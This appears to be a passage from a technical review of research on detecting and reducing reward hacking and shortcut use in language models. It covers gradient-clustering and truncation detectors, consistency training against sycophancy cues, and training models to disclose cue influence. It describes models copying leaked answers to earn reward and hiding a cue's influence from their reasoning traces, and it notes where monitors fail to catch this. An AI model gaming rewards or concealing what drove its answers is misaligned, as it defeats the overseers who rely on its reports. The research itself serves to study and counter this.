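In one experiment, the rewards on half of the problems were replaced with coin flips. Only 17.8% of the problems the method selected at the start had corrupted rewards, but this rose to 29.9% by step 100. The trained model averaged 44.4% on held-out mathematics competitions, compared with 37.2% under random selection. In another experiment, ten trusted problems from a number game were enough for the model to score 32.7% on that game, compared with 10.4% under random selection. Scoring the problems added about 65% to the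 compute needed for training.

Yang and colleagues also ran the control missing from SART, which was to train directly on their trusted problems. This improved results on the competition those problems came from, but not on others, which suggests that a trusted set can be more useful as a guide than as training data.

Examples with coin-flip rewards are easier to detect from their gradients than examples that teach a shortcut, because random rewards don't push the model in any consistent direction. A leak rewards the same behaviour every time, and some of what the model learns from leaky examples, such as how to format an answer, also helps on trusted problems. The gradients of leaky examples may therefore align quite well with those of the trusted set.

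Gradient alignment can also penalise good reasoning for being unusual. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a correct solution gets a bonus if its gradient resembles that of an expert's solution to the same problem. On six problems that the model had solved by clearly different methods, solutions that used the expert's method had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the expert's gradient, while correct solutions by other methods averaged 0.13.

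The bonus never reduces the reward for a correct solution. But training compares each solution with others to the same problem, so a correct solution that uses a different method from the expert's is at a disadvantage to one that uses the same method. Correct solutions became more alike during training, with their average cosine similarity rising from 0.10 to 0.42. This did no visible harm to accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 8.0% to 9.2% on the AIME 2026 competition, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 33.8% to 36.5%.

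### Clustering gradients without a trusted set

Nobody can build a trusted set around a leak that they haven't noticed. GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint), from Wang, Pham and colleagues, starts instead from a model's own responses, groups them by their gradients, and works out afterwards what the groups mean:

1. Choose the five layers where the model's internal activations change most from one layer to the next.
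2. Attach small adapters to those layers. For each response, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapters only.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shrinks it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving its direction relative to other gradients. Scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Label the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and treat the cluster with more clean responses as the clean one.

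A strong language model did the labelling in place of a human expert, without being told what the leak was. The score for a response then depends on its squared distances d_clean and d_hack from the two centres:

score = exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_clean) + exp(−d_hack))

A response with d_clean = 0.4 and d_hack = 0.9 scores 0.38, which is only slightly on the clean side. Wang, Pham and colleagues use the score to filter responses, but it could also be used as a weight.

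The labelling only has to identify the better cluster, and it did so even when its estimates were poor. On code, the labelling model classified 94% to 100% of the responses it was given from the clean cluster as clean. In a test that swapped the leaked solution for a wrong one, only 55% to 59% of them were clean, compared with fewer than 10% in the other cluster.

### GRIFT against TRACE and a text monitor

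GRIFT's main competitor, TRACE, uses no gradients. Wang, Joshi and colleagues designed it on the assumption that copying a leaked answer takes less work than solving the problem. They cut a reasoning trace off at several points, make the model answer immediately at each one, and average the reward over five sampled answers. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace shown to the model. For example, with cuts at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a model that copies the leak might get rewards of 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.95, while one that needs its reasoning might get 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, an average of 0.4. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

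In one of their examples, the model has to find how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, and the prompt begins with the leaked answer, 24. The model calculated −20, wrote that this was clearly incorrect, and then stated that the right count was 24. When the researchers forced it to answer early, it could already give 24.

TRACE can confuse easy problems with shortcuts, because a model that knows the answer at once also scores high. It also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess.

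Wang, Pham and colleagues compared GRIFT with TRACE and with a large language model that read the traces for signs of cheating. They used math problems with leaked answers, coding problems with leaked solutions, and multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. The logic questions have no leak, so a "hack" there is a correct answer with reasoning that GPT-5 judged unsound.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
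|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first 15 training steps | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Code | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Logic | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |

*F1 for detecting hacks*

At step 5, clustering the same mathematics responses by gradients gave an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for internal activations and 0.58 for the meaning of the text. The gradients therefore seem to carry some extra information.

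The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because always guessing the larger class can score well when the classes are unbalanced. At step 5, a comparison of text features lists 261 clean and 109 hacked responses in mathematics, and 32 clean and 226 hacked in logic. If the test data has the same counts, calling every logic response a hack would score 0.93 if F1 measures how well a method finds hacks, above GRIFT's 0.83, and calling every mathematics response clean would score 0.83 if F1 measures how well it finds clean responses, above GRIFT's 0.77. Averaging F1 over both classes would avoid this problem, but the paper does not mention doing so.

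TRACE does much better once a model has fully learned the shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it on three such models, again using mathematics with leaked answers. With its threshold tuned on labelled examples, its F1 was between 0.85 and 0.94. Their own detector, ConfLens, measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are for the first token of its answer at each cut, instead of sampling answers. Computing this score requires no reward or correct answer. ConfLens reached an F1 of about 0.9 on the same three models in less than a tenth of the time.

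GRIFT has the opposite pattern. On mathematics, its F1 fell from 0.67 at step 15 to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. The clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so when few clean responses remain, it groups many hacks with them. On logic, a third group of responses had appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77 because GRIFT sorts responses into only two.

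Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that early detection matters more, because a developer can still intervene. But a developer who hasn't found the leak won't know what share of responses use it. The labelled examples may give some warning. In mathematics, the labelling model marked as clean between 75% and 84% of the responses it saw from the clean cluster at steps 5 to 15, but only 55% at step 20.

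### Fine-tuning on what the filter keeps

Detecting hacks matters here mainly if it leads to better training data. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacks took over and switched to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They trained on a subset of the correct responses, selected with GRIFT, with TRACE or at random. The oracle is a model trained on prompts without leaks. Logic has no oracle because its questions always allow guessing.

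| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Reinforcement learning stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Oracle | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

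*Test accuracy. For mathematics and code, an answer counts only if the model also gets it right when the leak is wrong.*

GRIFT's selection gave the best result on all three tasks. In mathematics, 88% of its selected responses were clean by the swapped-answer test, compared with 71% of TRACE's. But in mathematics, most of the improvement over continued reinforcement learning came from stopping early, which preserved 24.8 points, while fine-tuning added 6.6. From the stopping point, fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection closed 37% of the gap to the oracle in mathematics and 22% in code.

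The test sets are small, with 440 mathematics problems, 271 code problems and 230 logic questions. GRIFT leads TRACE by about nine problems in mathematics and seven questions in logic, both less than one standard error if the results are independent. In code, it leads by about 21 problems, or 2.3 standard errors.

Code also provides the clearest evidence that the model came to rely less on the leak. When reinforcement learning stopped, the model scored 49.5% with the correct solution in the prompt, and it could solve 29.9% of problems only with this leak. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection cut this share to 9.5%, while fine-tuning on TRACE's selection raised it to 51.8%. In mathematics, the share was 11.5% when reinforcement learning stopped, 8.6% after GRIFT and 12.1% after TRACE.

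### What each method needs from people

These methods all avoid labelling every training example, but each needs some other information about which reasoning to trust.

| Method | What the developer supplies | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| SART | Trusted examples with answers and reasoning (500 in the experiments) | The shortcut also works on the trusted examples |
| GradAlign | Trusted problems with reliable answers (as few as 10) | The trusted problems don't represent the task |
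| Zheng and colleagues' bonus | An expert solution to every problem | A sound solution uses another method |
| Deng and colleagues' restriction | Clean data for a short fine-tuning run | Useful learning lies outside the clean directions |
| GRIFT | Labels for 32 responses at each checkpoint | Nearly all responses use the shortcut |
| TRACE | The training reward, and a starting model that doesn't use the shortcut | The model can guess or already knows the answer |
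| ConfLens | Labelled responses to set a threshold | Answers are long, as in code |

GRIFT needs the least human work of the gradient methods and is the only one that can start without examples known to be clean. TRACE needs no labels, but its threshold is too high if the starting model already exploits the leak. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using a small set of problems believed to be free of leaks, but this again requires trusted data.

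A detector could also help a developer build the trusted set that SART and GradAlign require. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified that the problem IDs contained answers, but it failed when a text monitor was used to form the groups. A developer who found a leak this way could remove it from a few dozen problems, put wrong answers in the IDs of some others, and use all of these problems as the trusted set. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

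## Can counterfactual examples train a model out of a shortcut?

A developer who has identified a shortcut can change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Suppose a training set has 100 yes-or-no questions, each with a remark from the user about which answer is right, and the user is right 90 times. For each question, the developer adds a copy in which the user favours the other answer, and keeps the target answer the same.

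| Training data | User is right | User is wrong | Agreement with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Copies with the opinion flipped | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 50% |

On the combined set, a model that repeats the user's opinion does no better than guessing. The counterfactual copies also make a model that already follows the opinion rely on it less, since the examples where the opinion is wrong have higher loss and so change the model more. With four options per question, the opinion is uninformative when it is right a quarter of the time. If it were always wrong, the model could use it to rule out an option.

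### Editing the reason instead of the shortcut

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton named this kind of data in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), but their edits worked the other way round. Crowdworkers changed film reviews just enough to turn positive ones negative, or the reverse. Whatever they left unchanged, such as the film's genre, then appeared with both labels, so this approach can neutralise shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

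Counterfactual editing can also neutralise valid reasons. If a review praises the plot and the acting, and the editor changes only the part about the plot, praise for the acting appears with both labels and looks uninformative. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that such data could keep models from learning valid features that the editors hadn't changed, and could strengthen existing shortcuts. The benefit was mostly limited to the factors that the editors had varied, which Joshi and He attributed to a lack of variety in the edits. Later work on reasoning has tested whether the benefit generalises further when the edits are more varied or change other parts of an example.

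### Changing the trace

*SCOTT* uses counterfactual examples against a model that jumps from the question to the answer. A teacher with 20 billion parameters writes two traces for each question, one for the correct answer and one for a randomly chosen wrong answer. A student with 3 billion parameters then trains on both:

L = − log p(r, a | q) − log p(a′ | q, r′)

Here q is the question, r and a are the correct trace and answer, and r′ and a′ are the wrong ones. The same question is now paired with two different answers, so the student needs the trace to determine which one to give.

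However, each example also carries a keyword, "Factual" or "Counterfactual". Among the factual examples, the question predicts the answer as well as before, so a student could learn to use the trace only when the keyword is "Counterfactual". The experiments suggest that this didn't fully happen. When the researchers replaced half the tokens in the students' own traces at random, accuracy fell further for students with counterfactual training than for those without it. A student trained on human-written explanations lost as little as 1.1 points on commonsense questions, so its answers mostly didn't depend on its trace. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, as measured by how much a trace helped a simulator predict the student's answer.

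FRODO, the method in *Making Reasoning Matter*, uses two models. One writes the reasoning steps and learns to prefer correct steps to irrelevant ones or ones that lead to another answer. The other reads the steps and answers. Like the student in *SCOTT*, it learns to give the wrong answer after the wrong steps. An extra loss is meant to make the correct answer score higher after correct steps than after wrong ones. The published formula has the sign reversed and would reward the opposite, though the code presumably differs.

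To measure how much the answering model relied on the steps, the researchers gave it steps written by GPT-4. They subtracted its accuracy with steps for an altered question from its accuracy with steps for the real one. On StrategyQA, this difference was 32.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning on traces, 39.9 with FRODO, and 34.6 with FRODO without the loss on wrong answers. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities affect each other, FRODO raised the difference only from 29.2 to 31.2. FRODO also raised accuracy from 65.1% to 82.1% on StrategyQA and from 84.2% to 93.5% on QuaRel. Its accuracy advantage was smaller on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained on science questions and tested on StrategyQA, FRODO scored 69.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 67.6%.

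Both methods tie the answer more closely to the trace, but a cue in the prompt can still steer the trace itself.

### Changing the prompt

To deal with that problem, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, edited the prompt and left the trace alone:

1. Ask GPT-3.5 a question without any cue, and keep its trace and answer.
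2. Add a remark to the question in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the original trace and answer to the new prompt.

The researchers wanted the suggestion to be unrelated to the answer, so it is sometimes right. The method doesn't require correct answers, because the training target is whatever the model wrote without the cue. Half of the 10,000 examples contained reasoning and half contained only an answer. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on its own responses to prompts without cues.

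The evaluation measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. All the test questions came from datasets not used for training.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
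| Black square marks the right answer in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to be compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

*Effect of the cue in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and for order, the figure is how often the answer changed.*

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%. The average effect of the other cues fell by 37%, though the control accounts for about a third of that. Variety in the edits mattered, as Joshi and He would have predicted. The training set included 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion. With only one wording, the average reduction was 20%.

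The model seems to have learned something narrower than general consistency. Chua and colleagues suggest that most of the cues anchor the model on an answer option, whereas a wrong argument can lead it to copy flawed steps, and the order of two responses adds no text for it to ignore. Training also failed to make the model more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

The method did reduce errors that the filters on soundness and consistency would struggle to catch. The share of GPT-3.5's MMLU traces that contained coherent reasoning for a wrong answer suggested by a cue fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% afterwards.

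### Transfer to cues that nobody edited

Later studies have tried the method on newer models and moved the target from the text to the model's internal activations. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models so that their activations at the end of a prompt with a cue matched those for the clean prompt. A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows why this might work. Copying in the clean prompt's activations while the model read the prompt with the cue raised the rate at which it resisted a wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce similar activations itself raised the rate to 64%. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on activations and training on text reduced sycophancy about equally.

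Irpan and colleagues used only wrong suggestions in both training and the sycophancy test, so a model that had learned to reject whatever the user proposes would also do well on the test. Testing the trained models with correct suggestions would show whether this happened.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to spread their attention over the question in the same way with and without the cue. Averaged over five models, this reduced the effect of cues not seen in training to 1.9% of its original size, a far larger reduction than training on text achieved. The reduction is an improvement only if accuracy holds up, because a model that answers at random isn't influenced by cues either.

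Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got weaker transfer from the 2024 method in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained two models on prompts that quoted someone's argument for a wrong answer, then tested them with that cue and five others on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the suggested answer less often on the five new cues. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did not improve on average, mainly because it became more likely to stick to a wrong answer the researchers had planted in its previous turn.

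Training on text also made both models less likely to mention the cue when their answer had switched to it. The target traces come from prompts without cues and never mention one, so the loss penalises mentioning the cue. Chua and colleagues could hardly have observed this drop, because GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned the cues to begin with. Part of the drop could arise because training removes most of the switches that a cue causes, so a larger share of the remaining switches happen by chance and there is no influence to mention. That explanation is less convincing for gpt-oss-20b on the new cues, where switching was as common as before.

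Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, leaves the wording of the trace free. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without, and reinforcement learning rewards each response to the prompt with the cue by

reward = −(p_cue − p_clean) · (T − p_cue)

where p_cue and p_clean are the shares of responses that give the suggested answer, and T is 1 if this response gives it and 0 otherwise. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. When the shares are equal, every reward is zero.

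With only 64 training questions, rate matching reduced switching on the new cues in both models, and neither model became significantly less likely to mention any of those cues. On the trained cue, rate matching reduced switching less than training on text did, and gpt-oss-20b mentioned that cue less often after training. These results are noisy. Before training, the models answered only 11% to 13% of the exam questions correctly, so many of their switches probably happened by chance.

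Nearly all the cues in these experiments point to a particular answer, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of shortcuts, such as a regularity in how problems are worded. Chua and colleagues' results on order and paraphrases are discouraging about such transfer.

### Removing a shortcut without retraining

A developer can also apply counterfactual edits when the model is in use. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, asked models to grade a mathematics solution that came with the user's opinion. They asked each question three times, with the user calling the solution correct, calling it incorrect, and being unsure, and averaged the three predictions. The user's real opinion can't affect the average, because the three prompts are the same whatever that opinion is.

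The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, controlling the strength of the shortcut. In the strongest condition, the user said that 95% of the incorrect solutions and only 5% of the correct ones were incorrect. The test reversed these proportions. The models answered with a single letter, so the experiments don't involve chains of thought.

| Incorrect solutions that the user calls incorrect in training | Ordinary prediction | Average over edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
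|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| 75% | 0.585 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
| 95% | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |

*Probability that a model scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, after fine-tuning on answers only. Guessing gives 0.5.*

At 75%, averaging did as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. At 95%, it removed most of the damage but still did much worse than balanced fine-tuning, probably because the shortcut was so reliable that the models learned less about grading. Averaging can't make up for that, since it only cancels the cue's influence. On an easier task, telling attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut, both approaches reached 0.945 even at 95%.

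A good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions. At 95%, averaging graded only 52.1% of the solutions correctly, compared with 71.5% for balanced fine-tuning. Matton and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. In an idealised model, each version of the prompt shifts the log-odds that the solution is correct by

λ(s) = log [ P(s | correct) / P(s | incorrect) ]

where s is the user's opinion. With the training proportions above, "incorrect" shifts the log-odds by ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, while "correct" and "unsure" each shift them by ln(0.475/0.025) = +2.94. Two of the three prompts therefore favour a passing grade, and the average falls below 50% only when the solution's true chance of being correct is under about 13%. Counting the "incorrect" prompt twice would remove the tilt, but someone would need to know the training proportions to choose that weight.

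Matton and colleagues also tried weighting each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. This helped when fine-tuning had covered the text of the questions as well as the answers, raising the mathematics score from 0.700 to 0.745. But when fine-tuning had covered only the answers, it lowered the biographies score from 0.945 to 0.814. They therefore added a procedure that chooses between the two weightings without labelled data.

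Averaging is mainly useful for people who can't retrain a model. Without fine-tuning, the same six models scored 0.113 on mathematics when the users' opinions were misleading, and averaging raised this to 0.609. It takes three queries instead of one, and it lowers performance if the cue is informative. When the test kept the training proportions of the 95% condition, ordinary prediction scored 0.964 and averaging scored 0.676.

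### Faulty edits and unknown shortcuts

All these methods rely on each edit changing only the cue. Suppose 20% of the flipped copies in the opening example had kept the old opinion by mistake. The user would be right in 26% of the copies and 58% of the combined set, so training would still reward copying the user. An edit can also change the correct answer, which leaves the example with a wrong target.

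Replacing a stock sentence avoids both errors, but ordinary text is harder to edit. To change the gender in a biography, Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus rewrite pronouns, names and email addresses. They then discarded any rewrite that failed Claude Sonnet's review or any of five automatic checks.

Even correct edits can create a new shortcut. The training data had 13,064 biographies of male attorneys but only 173 of male paralegals. Balancing the set would require many edited paralegal biographies and hardly any edited attorney ones, so a model could learn to predict "paralegal" from the editor's style. Matton and colleagues prevented this by using equal numbers of edited biographies from each profession.

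A model can also learn too broad a lesson from the edits. After consistency training, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) did the opposite and trained models to accept premises such as Paris being in Italy. Llama 3.1 8B then did worse on questions where the premise was irrelevant.

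Consistency training carries a further risk because it treats the model's clean response as the standard. If that response is bad, the training spreads it to more prompts. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani that found consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment.

A developer can't flip a cue they haven't noticed. They have to find it first, for example by comparing groups of responses as Wang, Joshi and colleagues did, or hope that training on other cues transfers to it. Kaushik and colleagues instead edited the valid reasons, which doesn't require anyone to find the shortcut, but the editors have to know the valid reasons and vary all of them.

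## Can counterfactual examples train a model to disclose the shortcuts it uses?

Consistency training tries to stop a cue from changing the model's answer. A developer can instead leave the cue's effect alone and train the model to disclose it, so that a reader or a program can catch the answers that depended on the cue. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training a model to describe its behaviour accurately, as disclosure training does, from training it to behave as it describes. They expect each kind to help with the other, since a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to control. In the main experiments on disclosure, however, improving disclosure did not make models rely less on cues.

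### Five steps

Counterfactual Simulation Training, from Hase and Potts, works on pairs of questions:

1. Make two versions of each question. In the main setting, one version contains a cue, such as a fake answer key or a professor's opinion, and the other doesn't.
2. Have the model answer both versions with a chain of thought.
3. Show a simulator the question with the cue, the model's trace and its answer, and have it predict the model's answer to the version without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Have the simulator make the same prediction again without the trace.
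4. If the trace fails, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make faithful traces more probable and unfaithful ones less probable.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. All the questions have two options, so a simulator that detects that a cue changed the answer can also infer the model's answer without the cue.

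If the cue changed the answer, the rewriter must begin the new trace with strong reasons for the answer the model gave without the cue, then write that the model is switching because of the cue, and end with the answer it gave with the cue. If the cue didn't change the answer, the rewriter must write that in the trace.

In one question, a wife ate the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and the model must say whether this was morally unacceptable. The user adds that they think the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered yes without this remark and no with it. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its trace but gave a different reason for answering no, that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then said it would adjust its response to the user's view and still answered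 no.

### How much each trace counts

The example weight R depends on whether the trace helped the simulator:

| Prediction with the trace | Prediction from the answer alone | R |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

Without the trace, the simulator usually predicts that the cue made no difference. So in most cases, a trace gets 5 if it correctly mentions the cue's influence and 1 if it correctly mentions none. It gets −1 if it omits the cue's influence and −5 if it mentions an influence the cue didn't have.

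With this weight included, the method's contrastive loss is

− R · log p(good) − 0.4 · |R| · log(1 − p(bad))

where each R belongs to the trace in its own term. The published formula has no absolute value in the second term. A negative R there would make the bad trace more probable, so the code presumably uses only its size.

Because the weight applies to the answer as well as the trace, training the model to disclose its reliance on a cue also trains it to rely on the cue. Suppose a cue changes 35% of the answers, and every question ends up with a faithful trace. The answers that followed the cue then have 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 units of weight and the others have 0.65, so 73% of the weight goes to examples in which the model follows the cue.

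Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 can increase the share of answers that cues change. A lower weight can reduce that share while still improving disclosure, so it might suit a developer who wants both. Hase and Potts chose 5 as a balance, and added cue-free versions of 80% of the questions, at weight 1, to keep the model's answers to those versions stable. Before training, the six training cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU exam questions, and six different cues kept for testing changed 16%. With a weight of 5, the influence of cues stayed roughly constant in large enough models.

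The weighted loss worked better than training on all faithful traces equally and ignoring the rest. That comparison removed both the unequal weights and the bad traces, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Changing the strength of the penalty on bad traces from 0.4 to 0.1 or 1 made hardly any difference in early experiments.

### Measuring disclosure with G-mean

Accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a simulator detects the influence of cues. If cues change 16% of the answers, a simulator that always predicts no change is right 84% of the time and catches nothing. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean, or G-mean:

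G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of changed answers that the simulator correctly attributes to the cue. The false positive rate is the share of unchanged answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. A simulator that always predicts no change has a recall of 0, and one that always predicts a change has a false positive rate of 1, so both have a G-mean of 0.

The largest gains came on SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Training raised recall from 12% to 87%, with a false positive rate of 3%. If that rate was also 3% before training, G-mean rose from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 34% to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 92%. With a different simulator, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on SNLI, two sets of moral questions and a set of legal ones.

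When the simulator had only the answers, its G-mean stayed about the same, so the improvement with traces must come from what the model writes, not from answers becoming easier to predict. The evidence that the model followed cues as often as before is the measured influence rate, not G-mean, which doesn't depend directly on how often cues influence the model.

Models had some ability to disclose their shortcuts before training. When Hase and Potts described the simulation test to Qwen3-235B in its prompt, its G-mean on MMLU rose by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 for training. Asking the model for an exhaustive account of its reasoning, or quoting a definition of faithfulness, helped less. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer didn't help.

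### Rewriting, reinforcement learning and model size

Rewriting gives the model an example of disclosure that it might never produce by itself, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce disclosures that appear among the model's own samples. Hase and Potts compared the two on MMLU, with eight samples per question and no rewriting for reinforcement learning. Training with rewritten traces reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On cues the model had not seen in training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. These results used the most favourable setup for reinforcement learning, in which the simulator reasoned before predicting, and reinforcement learning did much worse with most other simulators.

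Reinforcement learning can improve disclosure. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* inserted random words or a user's opinion into prompts and rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models using a correlation-based measure of faithfulness. Both models improved substantially on that measure.

Larger models gained more from training with rewritten traces, although they were no better at disclosure beforehand. On unseen cues, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both started with a G-mean of about 35%. After training, the small model reached 61% and the large one 70%. The large model wasn't clearly better than one with 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model disclosed real influence more often, but it also reported influence more often when there was none.

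### Questions that differ in other ways

The method can also use pairs that differ in something other than a cue. A language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different mixture of substances. Hase and Potts keep only questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer, so the simulator can't succeed just by answering the question itself.

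In one pair, the model had to decide whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. It answered no, with the explanation that he might be on a street. The simulator inferred that the model would answer yes if the man were on a mountain trail, but the model still answered no. After training, the model's explanation was that he might just be standing there, and the simulator predicted its answer correctly.

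The average gains were small. On SNLI, the advantage of seeing the trace rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points of accuracy, and on questions about justice it rose from 1.5 to 3. On everyday moral questions and legal questions, the simulator improved as much without the traces as with them, so the model's answers had become more consistent but its reasoning was no more informative. On MMLU, nothing improved. Hase and Potts suggest that the method works better on questions that test a skill than on questions that test knowledge. Rewriting was also harder here, succeeding for at most 70% to 80% of the traces that needed it, compared with nearly all in the cue setting.

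Neither training on cues nor training on these general questions improved predictions on the other. For example, a model that learns to admit it deferred to a professor apparently doesn't also learn to explain what it counts as hiking.

### Does the model only learn a stock confession?

Because the rewritten traces follow a template, the model may have learned to produce an admission regardless of what determined its answer. The false positive rate rules out the simplest version of this, in which the model produces an admission whenever a cue is present.

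A more refined version would report that the cue changed the answer whenever the answer agrees with the cue. Suppose the cue points to each option half the time and changes 35% of all answers. In 1,000 questions, the report would be true for 350 and false for the 500 where the model would have given the cued answer anyway. In the remaining 150, the answer would differ from the cue and the model would report no influence. Recall would be 100%, but the false positive rate would be 500/650 = 77% and G-mean only 48%. The reported false positive rate of 3% shows that the model can distinguish answers that merely agree with a cue from answers changed by it, at least on SNLI.

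Even when the false positive rate is low, a large share of admissions can be false if cues rarely change the answer. With the SNLI figures, about 94% of admissions would be true if the cue changed 35% of answers, but only about 60% would be true if it changed 5%.

Disclosure carried over well to cues the model hadn't seen in training, which is evidence that it hadn't just memorised wording. The training cues were marks on an answer, leaked answer keys and endorsements from professors. The test cues included a user who would be fired without a certain explanation, and an answer from a ouija board. A sentence learned for the professors' endorsements wouldn't fit these cases. But all these cues point explicitly to an answer, so, as with consistency training, success on them is weak evidence about subtler shortcuts.

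Training a model to disclose its shortcuts worked much less well for cues that argue against an answer. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four such cues, including a comment that marks one option as incorrect. These cues changed 18% of its answers, nearly as many as the 22% changed by ordinary cues. Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% with ordinary cues, but only from 53% to 57% with these. The model had fitted its training examples perfectly, so it had learned to write the admissions without learning when they were true of new questions. Hase and Potts connect the failure to language models' trouble with negation. The failure is still surprising, because on a question with two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other.

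Some of the confessions used in training are probably false as well. When gpt-oss-120b answers the same MMLU question twice without any cue, its answers differ 4% of the time. Some of the switches in the training data may also be due to chance, but the rewriter attributes them to the cue.

On balance, the model seems to have learned something about when explicit suggestions change its answers. Even if an admission correctly predicts the model's behaviour, it may not describe the computation behind that behaviour. Showing that it does would take tests on internal activations.

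### Disclosure before reinforcement learning

Training with a flawed reward can teach a model new shortcuts after it has learned to disclose old ones. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still discloses its shortcuts after such training. Its method, verbalization fine-tuning, comes before reinforcement learning and also uses edited traces.

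The researchers collected Llama-3.1-8B's responses to MMLU questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning trace didn't acknowledge this, they had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the model's reasoning from the version without the cue. Claude made small edits that added an admission of the cue's influence and changed the conclusion to match the cue. If the cue didn't change the answer, they used the reasoning from the version without the cue, unedited. Llama's own traces almost never included an admission, so Claude wrote nearly all the admissions.

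In one example, the cue suggests that the model has already answered B to a question about a state law and trade with Cuba. Claude's version considers the options, notes the influence of the earlier response, and concludes B because of it. These edits can make the cue part of the argument for the wrong answer, whereas the rewrites in Counterfactual Simulation Training first argue for the answer the model would have given without the cue.

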